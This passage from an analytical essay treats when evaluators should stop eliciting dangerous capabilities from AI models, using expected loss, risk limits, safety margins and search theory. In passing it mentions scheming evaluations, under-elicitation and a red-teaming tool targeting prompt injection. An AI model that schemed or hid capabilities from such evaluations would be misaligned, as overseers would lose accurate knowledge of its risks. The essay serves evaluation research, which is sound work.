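But the model doesn't yield a stopping rule. Bova and colleagues deliberately leave out the harm that a dangerous model would cause, and they assign no loss to a missed crossing that could be compared with the cost of a test. Someone who added c and L could derive a rule much like the evaluator's, but would also need the sensitivity rates, and the paper explains why these are hard to get. Its examples are Apollo Research's tests for scheming (using deception to pursue misaligned goals) and METR's tests of autonomous research. Results like these combine several test suites and may include false positives, and translating them into rates would require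 further experiments on how well each measure is calibrated. Bova and colleagues left a full case study to future work.

The model does show a risk in how a budget is divided over time. In one simulation, investment in new tests starts high and then falls as competition between developers intensifies. The early tests track the danger well for a while, and the gap between its measured and true levels shrinks. Once models pass the range those tests cover, the gap widens suddenly just beyond the threshold. An evaluator's good record up to that point would no longer be evidence that its tests were accurate. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests well above it.

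### When the answer no longer matters

A developer can also make the next round worthless by deciding to apply the stronger safeguards anyway. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model crossed the relevant threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had been able to for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, as "High" in biological and chemical capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model launched in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

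As a model approaches a threshold, the evidence becomes ambiguous and a clear answer takes longer to reach. The developer can save that time by classifying the model, as a precaution, as over the threshold and releasing it with the safeguards in place.

Whether this is better than searching depends on the cost of putting safeguards on a model that doesn't need them, which the example has so far ignored. That cost includes engineering time and the refusal of requests from legitimate users, such as biologists. Suppose it is $3 million. At the 10% prior, the developer gains $50 million one time in ten and wastes $3 million nine times in ten, so precaution is worth $2.3 million more on average than releasing the model untested with ordinary safeguards. Searching for up to ten rounds, and using ordinary safeguards if they all fail, is worth about $4.4 million more, after paying for the rounds,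 because it usually avoids the $3 million cost of unneeded safeguards.

Precaution is better than searching only if needless safeguards cost less than about $675,000. That figure rises to about $1.8 million if elicitation can't reveal one capability in five, because safeguards also protect against capabilities that no round would have found. This is probably the best argument for precaution, since it holds even if the evaluator's methods are poor, as long as the safeguards work.

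A developer that has already decided on precaution may stop testing because the next round can't change its decision, when a short series of rounds would have shown that the precaution was unnecessary. With the same numbers as before, and precaution at $3 million as the best current choice, one failed round would lower the chance of the capability from 10% to 7.2%, which is still high enough to justify precaution. A success would justify it too, so a single round is worth nothing. After two failures the chance is 5.2%, and ordinary safeguards become the better choice. Two rounds together are therefore worth about $250,000 and cost less than $100,000. Howard's bidding example has the same feature. Learning both unknown numbers is worth 29/96, slightly more than the 28/96 total from learning each one alone.

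Precaution also leaves the developer not knowing how far the model is from the threshold. A model that is barely over it and one that is far past it get the same label, although the second needs stronger safeguards. The next model is harder to assess too, because the Frontier Model Forum's shortcut of comparing it with an older model works only if the developer has judged the older one safe without safeguards.

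Bova and colleagues reach a related conclusion from their simulations. If evaluators care only about whether a model has crossed one threshold, they lose track of how fast danger is rising and may be unprepared for what comes after. Most thresholds have another above them. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level above High, and Anthropic still had to show that Claude Opus 4 did not need the protections of the next level up. Treating a model as over the lower threshold doesn't show whether it has crossed the higher one. The developer hasn't yet applied the higher level's safeguards, so successful elicitation at that level would still change what the developer does. The money saved by stopping at the lower threshold is usually better spent on testing for the higher one than kept.

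## How far should higher stakes raise the bar?

In the worked example, a missed capability would have cost $50 million, and the evaluator stopped after ten failed rounds. If that loss, L, were $500 million, perhaps because the company would publish the model's weights and couldn't add safeguards afterwards, she should search for longer. How much longer depends mainly on how well she knows the detection probability, d.

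### When she knows how good her method is

If d is 30%, she stops after 17 rounds instead of 10. A round breaks even when the chance that the model has the capability falls to c / (dL), which is 0.033% instead of 0.33% when L is ten times larger. Each failure multiplies the odds by 0.7, so cutting them tenfold takes six or seven more failures, whatever the starting odds. The number of rounds therefore grows with the logarithm of the stakes. The seven extra rounds cost at most $350,000, which is small compared with the extra $450 million of possible loss.

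This helps an evaluator who can't estimate L precisely. If her estimate is off by a factor of ten, her plan is off by only six or seven rounds.

### When she doesn't

Few evaluators have measured d, and a measurement on one model may not carry over to a stronger one. For example, according to Redwood Research, fine-tuning a model on human demonstrations may not bring out its best performance, because the model may do better with strategies unlike any human's.

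Suppose she has no idea how good her method is and treats every value of d from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the model has the capability, the chance that k rounds all miss it is the average of (1 − d)^k over all those values, which is 1/(k + 1). After k misses, the chance that the next round finds it, if it is there, is 1/(k + 2). The next round is then worth

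L × p0 / [(k + 2)(p0 + (1 − p0)(k + 1))]

and she stops when this falls below c. With her other numbers unchanged, the two assumptions about d give these stopping points:

| Loss avoided (L) | Rounds if d is 30% | Rounds if d could be anything |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 4 | 2 |
| $50 million | 10 | 9 |
| $500 million | 17 | 32 |
| $5 billion | 23 | 104 |
| $50 billion | 30 | 332 |

A failure makes the capability less likely, and when she doesn't know d, it also suggests that the method is weak. After 30 failures, she should expect the next round to have only about a 3% chance of revealing the capability if it is there. The chance that the capability is there and the chance that a round would find it both shrink roughly in proportion to 1/k, so the value of the next round shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k². A tenfold increase in L therefore justifies about √10, or 3.2, times as many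 rounds.

She also learns less from each failure when d is unknown. After 17 failures at a known d of 30%, the chance that the capability is there is 0.026%, while after 32 failures at an unknown d it is still 0.34%.

The square root comes from the uniform prior, which is fairly optimistic because it puts the average d at 50%. If she thinks weak methods are more likely than strong ones (a prior density proportional to 1/√d), she goes from 12 rounds to 61, and the number grows roughly as L to the power of two thirds. The number of rounds rises faster with the stakes when she trusts her method less.

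When the stakes are high enough, it is better to apply the safeguards without searching. With L at $500 million and d unknown, the 32-round plan costs about $1.5 million on average and leaves an expected loss of another $1.5 million, for a total of $3.0 million. Applying the safeguards without testing costs $2.7 million on average, using the earlier figure of $3 million for safeguards that a model doesn't need. She is therefore slightly better off not searching, although searching was the better choice at $50 million.

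The case for safeguards is even stronger if some capabilities are beyond all her methods. If one in five is out of reach, a 2.2% risk remains however much she searches, and the expected loss from it is now about $11 million.

### How much evidence a release needs

An evaluator can also start from the release decision and ask how strong a null result has to be. Kaur derives the answer from the costs of the two possible errors. Let R be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of a needless delay, and let O be the prior odds that the model is unsafe. The developer should release when

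(chance it is unsafe) × (cost of an unsafe release) ≤ (chance it is acceptable) × (cost of a needless delay)

Rearranged, this says that the odds of danger after testing must be no more than 1/R. Those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the test result. A null result therefore justifies release only if its likelihood ratio is at most

1 / (R × O)

If a regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as costly as a delay, and starts from even odds, the null result must make the odds of danger 100 times smaller. Kaur works out how many clean runs that takes, assuming that an acceptable model produces harm half as often as an unsafe one:

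| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 921,028 |

Kaur has short test prompts in mind. Running as many tests on agents would be much more expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's Zero Energy network had a median cost of $168. At that price, 915 runs would cost about $154,000 and 92,097 runs about $15.5 million.

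The stakes matter much less here than the rarity of the harm. By the same formula, raising R from 100 to 1,000 increases the required runs from 915 to 1,372, whereas a harm ten times rarer needs ten times as many runs. The prior also affects the number of runs. With R at 100, the worked example's prior of 10% requires 478 runs. At prior odds of 1 to 100, the required ratio is 1, and the developer may release the model without testing it. A developer that sets its own prior can therefore control how much testing it has to do.

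Kaur's threshold is a minimum for release, so the evaluator can't use it to decide when to stop. In the worked example, where needless safeguards cost $3 million, R is about 17 and the required ratio is 0.54. Two failed rounds give a ratio of 0.49, which meets the threshold, but she should go on to ten. If L is $500 million, the minimum is nine failed rounds when d is 30% and 18 when d is unknown, and she should go well past it in both cases.

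A policy can easily respond to higher stakes by requiring a higher confidence level. Going from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more clean runs. METR acknowledged in its protocol that potentially catastrophic capabilities may call for much more than 95% confidence, but doubted that the change would matter much, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the threshold is in the right place.

### A fixed limit on risk

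All of this depends on L or R, and for the worst harms nobody has a good estimate of either. Many safety regulators use a fixed limit instead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. METR gave an example for AI developers: a less than 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over a company's lifetime, which might mean less than 0.1% for each of its next few increases in scale. METR was not recommending this level, and noted that it was much higher than most industries tolerate.

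Suppose the evaluator must reduce the chance of a missed capability to 0.1%. (This is a simplification, since a missed capability does not always lead to harm.) She needs 14 failed rounds if d is 30% and 110 if d is unknown. If the regulator makes the limit ten times stricter, she needs 20 rounds if d is 30% and 1,110 if d is unknown. With d unknown, the number of rounds grows in proportion to the strictness of the limit, because the limit does not depend on the resources each round uses. Under expected-loss reasoning, it grows only with the square root of the stakes. If one capability in five is out of reach, no number of rounds will meet the limit.

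The best argument for using expected loss when L is unknown is that a fixed limit also assumes a value for L. In the worked example, a limit of 0.1% is the break-even point for an L of about $167 million, so whoever picks that limit has implicitly picked that L. Existing limits don't suggest that regulators have found a better method. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people varies between industries and countries from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, and that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere. Expected-loss reasoning at least makes the assumed L explicit, and when d is known, it tolerates large errors in L.

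The strongest argument for a limit is that it constrains the people doing the estimating. The developer pays for each round, but the public would bear most of the loss from a missed capability, so a developer calculating its own expected loss will use too small an L. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A limit also works better when further rounds are worthless. At that point, an evaluator who leaves precaution out of her calculation stops, and the model ships with ordinary safeguards. Under a limit, the model can't ship that way, because the risk is still above the limit.

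A risk limit still requires someone to estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues consider this the main objection to using limits for AI, where there is little data on past incidents, and they add that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. An evaluator who claims to know that d is 30% needs 14 rounds, while one who admits she doesn't know needs 110. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform, but not solely determine, where a company sets its capability thresholds.

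Many industries combine the two approaches. They reject risks above an upper limit regardless of cost, and do nothing more about risks below a lower one. They reduce risks in between until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This principle is known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". If "grossly disproportionate" meant that a round cost ten times what it was worth (an invented factor), the evaluator would act as if L were ten times larger. With L at $50 million, she would do 17 rounds if she knew d and 32 if she didn't.

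Another option is to choose a plan that does tolerably well whatever L turns out to be. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty. They describe an alternative, robust decision making, which climate and disaster planners use to test each option against many plausible futures. Its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested. A small version for the worked example compares three plans in four possible situations. The figures are average total costs in millions of dollars, including rounds, missed capabilities and needless safeguards.

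| Plan | d is 30%, L is $50m | d is 30%, L is $500m | d unknown, L is $50m | d unknown, L is $500m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 rounds | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| Up to 32 rounds | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Safeguards, no testing | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The 32-round plan is at most about $0.9 million worse than the best plan for the situation. A ten-round plan can be $2.3 million worse, and using safeguards without testing can be $2.1 million worse. Someone who thinks L is between $50 million and $500 million should probably plan for $500 million, because searching too long costs less than stopping too soon.

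But this depends on L having an upper bound. If L could be $5 billion and d is unknown, the 32-round plan costs more than $16 million on average, and applying safeguards without testing is clearly safer. So expected-loss reasoning works well enough if the evaluator can estimate L to within a factor of about ten. If she can't, and the harm might be catastrophic, a fixed limit is better, mainly because cases that testing can't resolve then get stronger safeguards.

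### A safety margin instead of more elicitation

A developer can also stop earlier by acting on a lower score. Suppose that a model scoring 60% on some test suite would have the threshold capability. The developer could apply stronger safeguards to any model that scores 43% or more, instead of searching until it is sure of the model's best score. The 17-point safety margin allows for what further elicitation might have added. A model that scores 35% needs no further elicitation. If a model scores 50%, the developer can either search further or accept the safeguards.

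In its example protocol, METR gets the same result by instead raising the model's score to allow for later scaling and elicitation, then comparing it with the threshold. The adjustment depends on the developer's plans. A developer that is going to publish the weights has to allow for any fine-tuning outsiders might do.

The size of the margin should depend on how much later work tends to add. In METR's 2024 experiments on GPT-4, run partly to measure this, OpenAI's training added 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, while METR's own improvements added only 8. A developer that has tested only a raw model therefore needs a margin of more than 30 points. One that has already fine-tuned the model competently might need 8, or about 17 to cover the top of the uncertainty range (treating METR's two error margins as independent).

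METR gave reasons why its figures could be too high or too low. It had left out some kinds of task on which an agent built on a later model never succeeded, which may have inflated the differences between agents. But the tasks weren't specifically dangerous ones, and OpenAI had probably optimised less for dangerous tasks, so those may leave more room for easy gains. METR also had only limited access for fine-tuning. The figures also come from 2023 models. Stelling and colleagues point out that enhancements after training scale much further with reasoning models, because users can often get more capability by letting the model compute for longer.

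A wide safety margin can justify fairly weak elicitation. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on good practice for AI companies, accepts easier tests or weaker elicitation as long as the developer will be doing the full evaluation well by the time a model crosses the danger threshold. A developer could start with a strictly easier version of a test that takes little effort to run, and move to the real one only when a model starts to pass. But according to the post, core techniques such as fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning and basic tools can improve performance so much that a developer basically has to use them. With a margin wide enough to cover GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 100% on the buffer-overflow tests, almost any score above zero would count as a warning.

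Higher stakes call for a wider margin, and how much wider depends on how often very large gains occur. Suppose later gains follow a bell curve with a mean of 8 points and a standard deviation of 8 (an invented figure). A margin of 21 points then fails one time in 20, and a margin of 29 points fails one time in 200, so adding only 8 points cuts the failure rate tenfold. But if jumps like the one on the buffer-overflow tests are more common than a bell curve implies, the margin has to grow much faster, just as the number of rounds does when d is unknown.

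A developer can also narrow the margin by testing more often, because fewer new techniques accumulate between tests. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests testing every three months by default. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time effective computing power grew sixfold, and to set an alarm early enough that no model would cross a threshold between tests. The post criticises one alarm that Google DeepMind's researchers had tentatively proposed, which would go off when a model was *likely* within a sixfold increase of the threshold. To be safe, the alarm should go off while the model is almost certainly still more than a sixfold increase away. Otherwise a model could pass one test without setting it off and cross the threshold before the next.

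Expressing the margin in computing power puts bigger models and better elicitation on the same scale. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a preliminary write-up that by its own account contains a lot of guesswork, measures each technique by how much more training compute would give the same improvement. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth a fivefold increase. One such technique would use up most of a sixfold margin, and two that combined well would exceed it.

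Safety margins are becoming mandatory for some developers. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice requires a margin that allows for under-elicitation, improvements after the assessment, and people getting around safeguards.

A wide margin also catches models that aren't dangerous. To limit this drawback, METR suggested that developers respond to an early alarm by pausing for more thorough evaluation, and add expensive safeguards only if that evaluation shows they are needed. Developers then do careful elicitation only on models that come close to the threshold. METR also warned that there would be intense pressure for the new evaluation to produce the desired result, so independent experts should examine it.

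## How should limited effort be divided among prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning?

The calculations so far have assumed that every round takes the same effort and has the same chance of success. In practice, rewriting a prompt may take an afternoon and change little, while fine-tuning may take weeks and change a lot. An evaluator with limited resources therefore has to choose which method to try next as well as when to stop. The best choice depends on whether she wants to show that the model crosses a particular threshold or to find its highest score.

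### Reaching a threshold as cheaply as possible

In this invented example, the evaluator tries each method once and stops at the first success. One unit of cost is $10,000, and d is the chance that a method reveals the capability if the model has it.

| Method | d | Cost (c) | d per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| Scaffolding | 20% | 5 | 4% |
| Fine-tuning | 45% | 15 | 3% |

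If the methods succeed or fail independently, an evaluator should try them in descending order of d/c, where d is a method's chance of success and c is its cost. Suppose she tries methods A and B consecutively. If A goes first, she pays for B only if A fails, so the average cost is c_A + (1 − d_A)c_B. If B goes first, the average cost is c_B + (1 − d_B)c_A. The first sum is smaller exactly when d_A/c_A is larger than d_B/c_B. Any order that breaks the rule therefore contains a neighbouring pair that she could swap to save money. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) notes that the same rule is the well-known way to look for a lost object.

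The expected cost in the recommended order is

1 + 0.95 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.80 × 15 = 17.15

and in the reverse order it is

15 + 0.55 × 5 + 0.55 × 0.80 × 1 = 18.19

Either way, the chance that at least one method works is about 58%.

The saving is small, and the expected saving is even smaller because these figures assume that the model has the capability. With a prior of 10%, there is a 90% chance that the model lacks it, in which case every method fails and she spends all 21 units whatever the order. Averaged over both cases, she spends 20.62 units in the best order and 20.72 in the worst, a difference of about $1,000 on a programme of roughly $200,000.

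The choice of methods matters much more when the money may run out. If she has 15 units, the rule starts with prompting and scaffolding, which leaves too little for fine-tuning and gives her a 24% chance of success. Spending the whole budget on fine-tuning would give her 45%. Weitzman warns that ranking options one at a time can go wrong when the searcher can try only some of them. With three methods, she can list every combination she can afford and pick the one with the best chance.

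### Looking for the highest score

Sometimes the evaluator wants the best score she can get, for example to compare it with a threshold that includes a safety margin. The first success then no longer ends the search automatically, because another method might do better. Weitzman solved this problem for a searcher, Pandora, who faces several closed boxes. Each box has a known cost of opening and a prize drawn from a known distribution, independent of the others. Pandora may open as many boxes as she likes, in any order, and keeps only the best prize.

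The solution gives each box a reservation value, z. Suppose she already holds a prize worth z. Opening the box would gain her something only if it contained more than z, and z is the level at which that expected gain exactly equals the cost:

c = expected value of max(prize − z, 0)

She opens the box with the highest z first. She stops when the best prize she has found exceeds the z of every unopened box.

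Suppose that rewriting the prompt takes 2 units of effort and produces an improvement worth 10 half the time, and otherwise nothing. Its z is 6, because half of (10 − 6) is 2. An experimental scaffold takes 5 units and produces an improvement worth 30 a quarter of the time. Its z is 10, because a quarter of (30 − 10) is 5. The prompt has the higher average net return, 3 against 2.5, but the evaluator should try the scaffold first because its z is higher. If the scaffold works, she stops, because 30 is more than the prompt's z of 6. If it fails, she tries the prompt. This plan is worth 4.75 on average, compared with 4.25 for starting with the prompt.

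Weitzman's own example is an organisation choosing between two technologies. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240, and otherwise saves nothing. Omega should come first, even though alpha is cheaper, less risky and saves more on average. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, give reservation values of 70 for alpha and 140 for omega, without interest. Starting with omega is then worth 78 on average, and starting with alpha 75. Omega still came first in Weitzman's version, which charged interest and made omega take twice as long.

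The part of a box's distribution below z does not affect its place in the order. A scaffold that usually fails completely ranks the same as one that usually gives a mediocre result, as long as both have the same chance of a very good one. Weitzman concluded that gambles with a small chance of a large payoff are prime candidates to investigate early. Many evaluators probably do the reverse and keep refining the approach that already works.

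To use the rule, however, the evaluator has to decide how much each point of score is worth, and this varies widely. Ten extra points may change nothing when the model is far below the threshold, while one extra point close to it may trigger safeguards that cost millions of dollars. If only crossing the threshold matters, every success is worth the same and Weitzman's rule becomes the d/c rule. Weitzman's rule is most useful when the score itself matters, for instance when a developer is estimating how wide a safety margin the next model will need.

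### Methods that she can try many times

The analysis so far assumes one attempt per method, with known odds of success. But an evaluator can write dozens of prompts, and she learns how promising prompting is only by trying it. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation values remain optimal for a large class of learning rules, so Weitzman's approach still works under some of this uncertainty.

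The standard model of such problems is the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull earns money and teaches her about that machine, so she has to balance playing the machine that looks best against testing the others. The usual aim is to maximize total winnings, which means finding the machine with the highest average payout. This aim suits a doctor choosing between two treatments, because each patient's outcome matters.

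Because an evaluator reports only her best result, a bad round wastes effort but doesn't lower her score. She should therefore care about how high a method's scores can go, which may have little to do with their average. Suppose one method's scores average 40 with a standard deviation of 3, another's average 30 with a standard deviation of 10, and both follow bell curves. The second method is more likely to score above 50.

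| Rounds spent on one method | Expected best score, steady method | Expected best score, erratic method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| 5 | 43.5 | 41.6 |
| 10 | 44.6 | 45.4 |
| 20 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| 50 | 46.7 | 52.5 |

The erratic method is the better choice from nine rounds onwards. A standard bandit algorithm would steer her towards the steady one.

*The Max K-Armed Bandit* (Cicirello and Smith, 2005) introduced the version of the problem in which only the best single result counts. Its aim was to divide restarts among several randomised search programs, which is quite close to dividing rounds among elicitation methods. Under certain assumptions, the best strategy favours the method that has done best so far at a rate that grows double exponentially (an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially), so the leader soon receives nearly all the restarts. On two kinds of scheduling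 problem, this strategy beat others that shifted restarts to the leader faster or more slowly.

In *Extreme bandits*, Carpentier and Valko (2014) studied sources with heavy tails, meaning that very large values are rare but not extremely so. The chance of a result above x falls roughly as x^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail, and the expected best of n results grows roughly as n^(1/α). Collecting ten times as many results would multiply the expected best by about 3.2 if α were 2, but only by about 1.6 if α were 5. Their algorithm, ExtremeHunter, estimates the tail of each source, calculates an optimistic estimate of the best result each could produce, and samples the source with the highest estimate. They proved that it does almost as well as a searcher who knew from the start which source was best.

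The proof is of limited use to an evaluator. A percentage score can't exceed 100, so its tail can't be heavy in this sense, although a time horizon has no such ceiling. ExtremeHunter also has to sample every method many times before it starts choosing among them. For a search of 100 rounds, the formula requires about 450 opening rounds per method, even with ideal tails and its unknown constant set to 1, so the guarantee covers only much longer searches.

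Later work relies on weaker assumptions. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022) compares the tails of the sources in pairs and makes only minimal assumptions about their shape. However, *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (2021) cites a proof that, in general, no strategy can be guaranteed to match a searcher who always uses the single best source, even in a very long search.

*Max K-armed bandit* (2017) shows how to use ordinary bandit methods to search for the best extreme results. If the searcher treats every result below a high enough level as zero, then among heavy-tailed sources, the one with the highest average also has the best extremes. An evaluator who used a capability threshold as that level would see only zeros from every method until the search succeeded, so she couldn't use the results to choose between methods. As with a patience rule, she would need a score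 that shows partial progress.

### Choosing among many set-ups

The problem is slightly different when she already has a dozen promising set-ups and a fixed number of runs in which to find the best one. Only her final choice matters. Statisticians call this best-arm identification.

Successive halving is a simple way to divide a limited number of runs among set-ups. The evaluator gives every set-up a few runs, drops the worse half, doubles the runs per set-up for the rest, and repeats until one remains. With eight set-ups and 240 runs, she would run each set-up 10 times, then the best four 20 times each, then the best two 40 times each. The winner gets 70 runs, compared with 30 under an equal split.

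The early stages can throw out the best set-up. If one set-up solves a task 40% of the time and the other seven each solve it 20% of the time, the first stage drops the best one about 11% of the time, assuming she breaks ties at random. She can lower that chance by doing more runs in the first stage.

Extra runs don't help if the first stage favours the wrong set-ups. This can happen when evaluators save money by using short runs early and long ones later. On a long attack such as The Last Ones, a first stage at 10 million tokens would probably produce no completions, so evaluators would discard half the set-ups at random. Ranking them by steps completed would be better, but a scaffold that is good at long attacks may still look ordinary in a short run.

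### When one failure predicts another

The d/c rule and Weitzman's rule both assume that methods succeed or fail independently, but elicitation methods often fail for the same reason. Suppose that half of all capable models refuse the task, and that neither prompting nor scaffolding ever overcomes a refusal. On the other half, prompting works 10% of the time and scaffolding 40%. Fine-tuning works 45% of the time on both halves. Averaged over all capable models, the success rates are still 5%, 20% and 45%.

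If the evaluator follows the original order without looking at why the model failed, her expected effort is 17.30 units, almost the same as before. Suppose instead that she reads the records of the failed prompting runs. If the model refused, she goes straight to fine-tuning, and otherwise she builds the scaffold. Her expected effort falls to 14.80 units without lowering her chance of success. Reading the records saves her 2.5 units, more than twice what she would save by putting three independent methods in the best order.

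Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a searcher should open a box whose contents are highly correlated with the others, because it also reveals something about them. But he doubted that anyone could turn this into a simple rule. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) keeps his procedure but updates the odds and recalculates the reservation values after each box is opened. Beyhaghi and Cai report that, when the aim is to minimise costs, a generalised rule of this kind comes within a constant factor of the best order fixed in advance.

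Mathematicians have found the problem very hard to solve when there are many boxes and their contents are correlated. Someone with five methods can check every order on a laptop, but she doesn't know the odds, including how often scaffolding works after prompting has failed.

Odds from another model may not help much, because the scaffold that worked best on an evaluator's last model could easily be the wrong one to start with on the next. In Starace's comparison of three scaffolds, the multi-agent scaffold beat the plain loop on the harder questions for Anthropic's models, but not for OpenAI's or Google's. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with the plan-first scaffold was the most accurate combination on those questions, and also the cheapest. Starace had predicted that planning first would help most on tasks that involved reading files, but it didn't.

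### Methods that work only together

Methods can also work better together than separately. Suppose a model scores 10%, a new scaffold alone raises this to 14%, and fine-tuning alone raises it to 16%, but fine-tuning the model to use the scaffold raises it to 45%. An evaluator who tests the methods separately sees two small gains and may well conclude that the model is near its limit. Weitzman's rule doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the searcher keeps only the best prize, while here two prizes are worth more together. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) examines which other payoffs a rule of this kind would be optimal for, and notes that Weitzman did not expect his rule to extend to such problems.

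An evaluator can treat each combination of methods as a separate option. Three methods give seven options, which is manageable, but ten give 1,023, so she has to judge which combinations are likely to matter. Scaffolding and fine-tuning are an obvious pair, because a model may need training to use an unfamiliar scaffold well.

Some methods also have to be tried in a fixed order. For example, an evaluator has to build a scaffold before she can train a model on successful runs in it. Beyhaghi and Cai describe a version of Weitzman's rule that is still optimal when each option has at most one prerequisite. When an option can become available in several ways, it is in general computationally intractable to find a plan even a small fraction as good as the best one. This is more of a problem for long lists of methods than for short ones.

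### Pilots and slow starters

Fine-tuning can be done in stages. Suppose the evaluator can spend 2 of the 15 units on a pilot with a small set of training examples. Half the time the pilot looks promising, and completing the fine-tuning then succeeds 90% of the time. The other half of the time, fine-tuning would never have worked, and the evaluator stops after the pilot. The overall chance of success is still 45%, but the expected effort falls from 15 units to 8.5. This raises fine-tuning's d/c to 5.3%, above that of prompting, and moves it from last place to first.

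When the model has the capability, the pilot lowers the expected effort for the whole search from 17.15 units to 11.66. When the model lacks it and the pilot correctly looks unpromising, the search takes 8 units instead of 21. Beyhaghi and Cai describe the general result: if the searcher can inspect a box in stages and give up after any of them, the best plan is to recalculate the box's reservation value at each stage and always continue with the box that has the highest value.

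The danger of a small pilot is that some methods work only after a lot of effort. Fifty training examples may teach a model nothing useful, while five thousand would have been enough. Researchers call problems in which an option improves with use "rising bandits". Suppose the pilot wrongly looks unpromising for a third of the projects that would have worked, so that fine-tuning succeeds only 30% of the time. If the prior probability that the model has the capability is 10%, the pilot saves the evaluator about $124,000 on average. But it also lowers her overall chance of finding the capability, if the model has it, from 58% to 47%. With $50 million at stake, this adds about $570,000 to the expected loss.

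A pilot can help an evaluator decide which methods to try first, but when the stakes are high, a poor pilot result is a weak reason to drop a method. If she has time for the rest of the work, she should usually return to an unpromising method after trying the others, unless the pilot has a good record of predicting the final result.

### Adaptive allocation in red-teaming

In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft tested a bandit method on a related problem, red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or faulty behaviour. They used it to divide a test budget among 12 categories of risk, such as prompt injection and hallucination. One AI model writes the tests, the model being tested responds, and another model judges the response.

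CART chooses most of its categories by Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm. For each category, the program keeps a probability distribution over the failure rate, based on the failures and passes so far. To choose a category this way, it draws one random value from each distribution and picks the category with the highest value. It usually picks categories that fail often, but it sometimes picks a category with few tests because that category's distribution is wide.

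In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 covered each category once and found no failures, and the thirteenth found one. Of the 87 tests after the first 12, 58 (67%) went to the two weakest categories. In a separate experiment on the model Kimi K2.6, Zhang and colleagues tried 49 pairings of test-writing and judging models. The judges recorded failures in 8.1% to 77% of the adaptive tests, compared with 0% to 5.5% when the testers replayed a fixed set of prompts.

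That gap doesn't isolate the value of the allocation, because CART also rewrites its prompts in response to earlier results, while the fixed set never changes. Zhang and colleagues did not run the rewritten tests with the budget spread evenly. They ran each pairing once and gave no confidence intervals. The categories are also kinds of failure, whereas the evaluator has to divide her effort among ways of eliciting a capability. CART has 12 strategies for constructing a test, but it picks among them at random when pursuing weaknesses.

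CART's objective would also need to change. CART directs tests towards categories that fail often, so a category with many minor failures can use up money that might have exposed one rare and serious ability. If every method has failed ten times, Thompson sampling gives them identical distributions and splits the next rounds evenly, even if one method costs fifteen times as much as another. To adapt CART for elicitation, an evaluator would have to score partial progress, allow for cost, and start from her own estimates of what each method can do.

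## What can be borrowed from software testing?

Software testers have worked on a similar problem for about half a century. They can always run another test, each week of testing costs money, and no number of clean tests proves that the last fault is gone. Some of their methods give a date for stopping, which most elicitation guidance does not.

### The cheapest time to release a program

Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, described how the number of faults that testers have found grows over time. Testers call this a software reliability growth model, because the program becomes more reliable as the team fixes what it finds. The model assumes that the faults are independent, that all are equally easy to find, and that the team fixes each one it finds. If the program starts with a faults on average,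 and the testers find any particular fault at a constant rate b per week, the expected number found by week t is

a(1 − e^(−bt))

The curve rises quickly at first and flattens as it approaches a. The expected number of faults left is a × e^(−bt).

In 1980 Okumoto and Goel used this curve to find the cheapest time to release the program. Let c1 be the cost of fixing a fault before release, c2 the cost of fixing one after release, and c3 the cost of a week of testing. If the team releases at week T, it should expect to pay

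c1 × a(1 − e^(−bT)) + c2 × a × e^(−bT) + c3 × T

Another week of testing costs c3 and finds about ab × e^(−bT) faults, each of which saves c2 − c1. The team should stop when the week's cost equals its savings, which gives

T = (1/b) ln[ab(c2 − c1)/c3]

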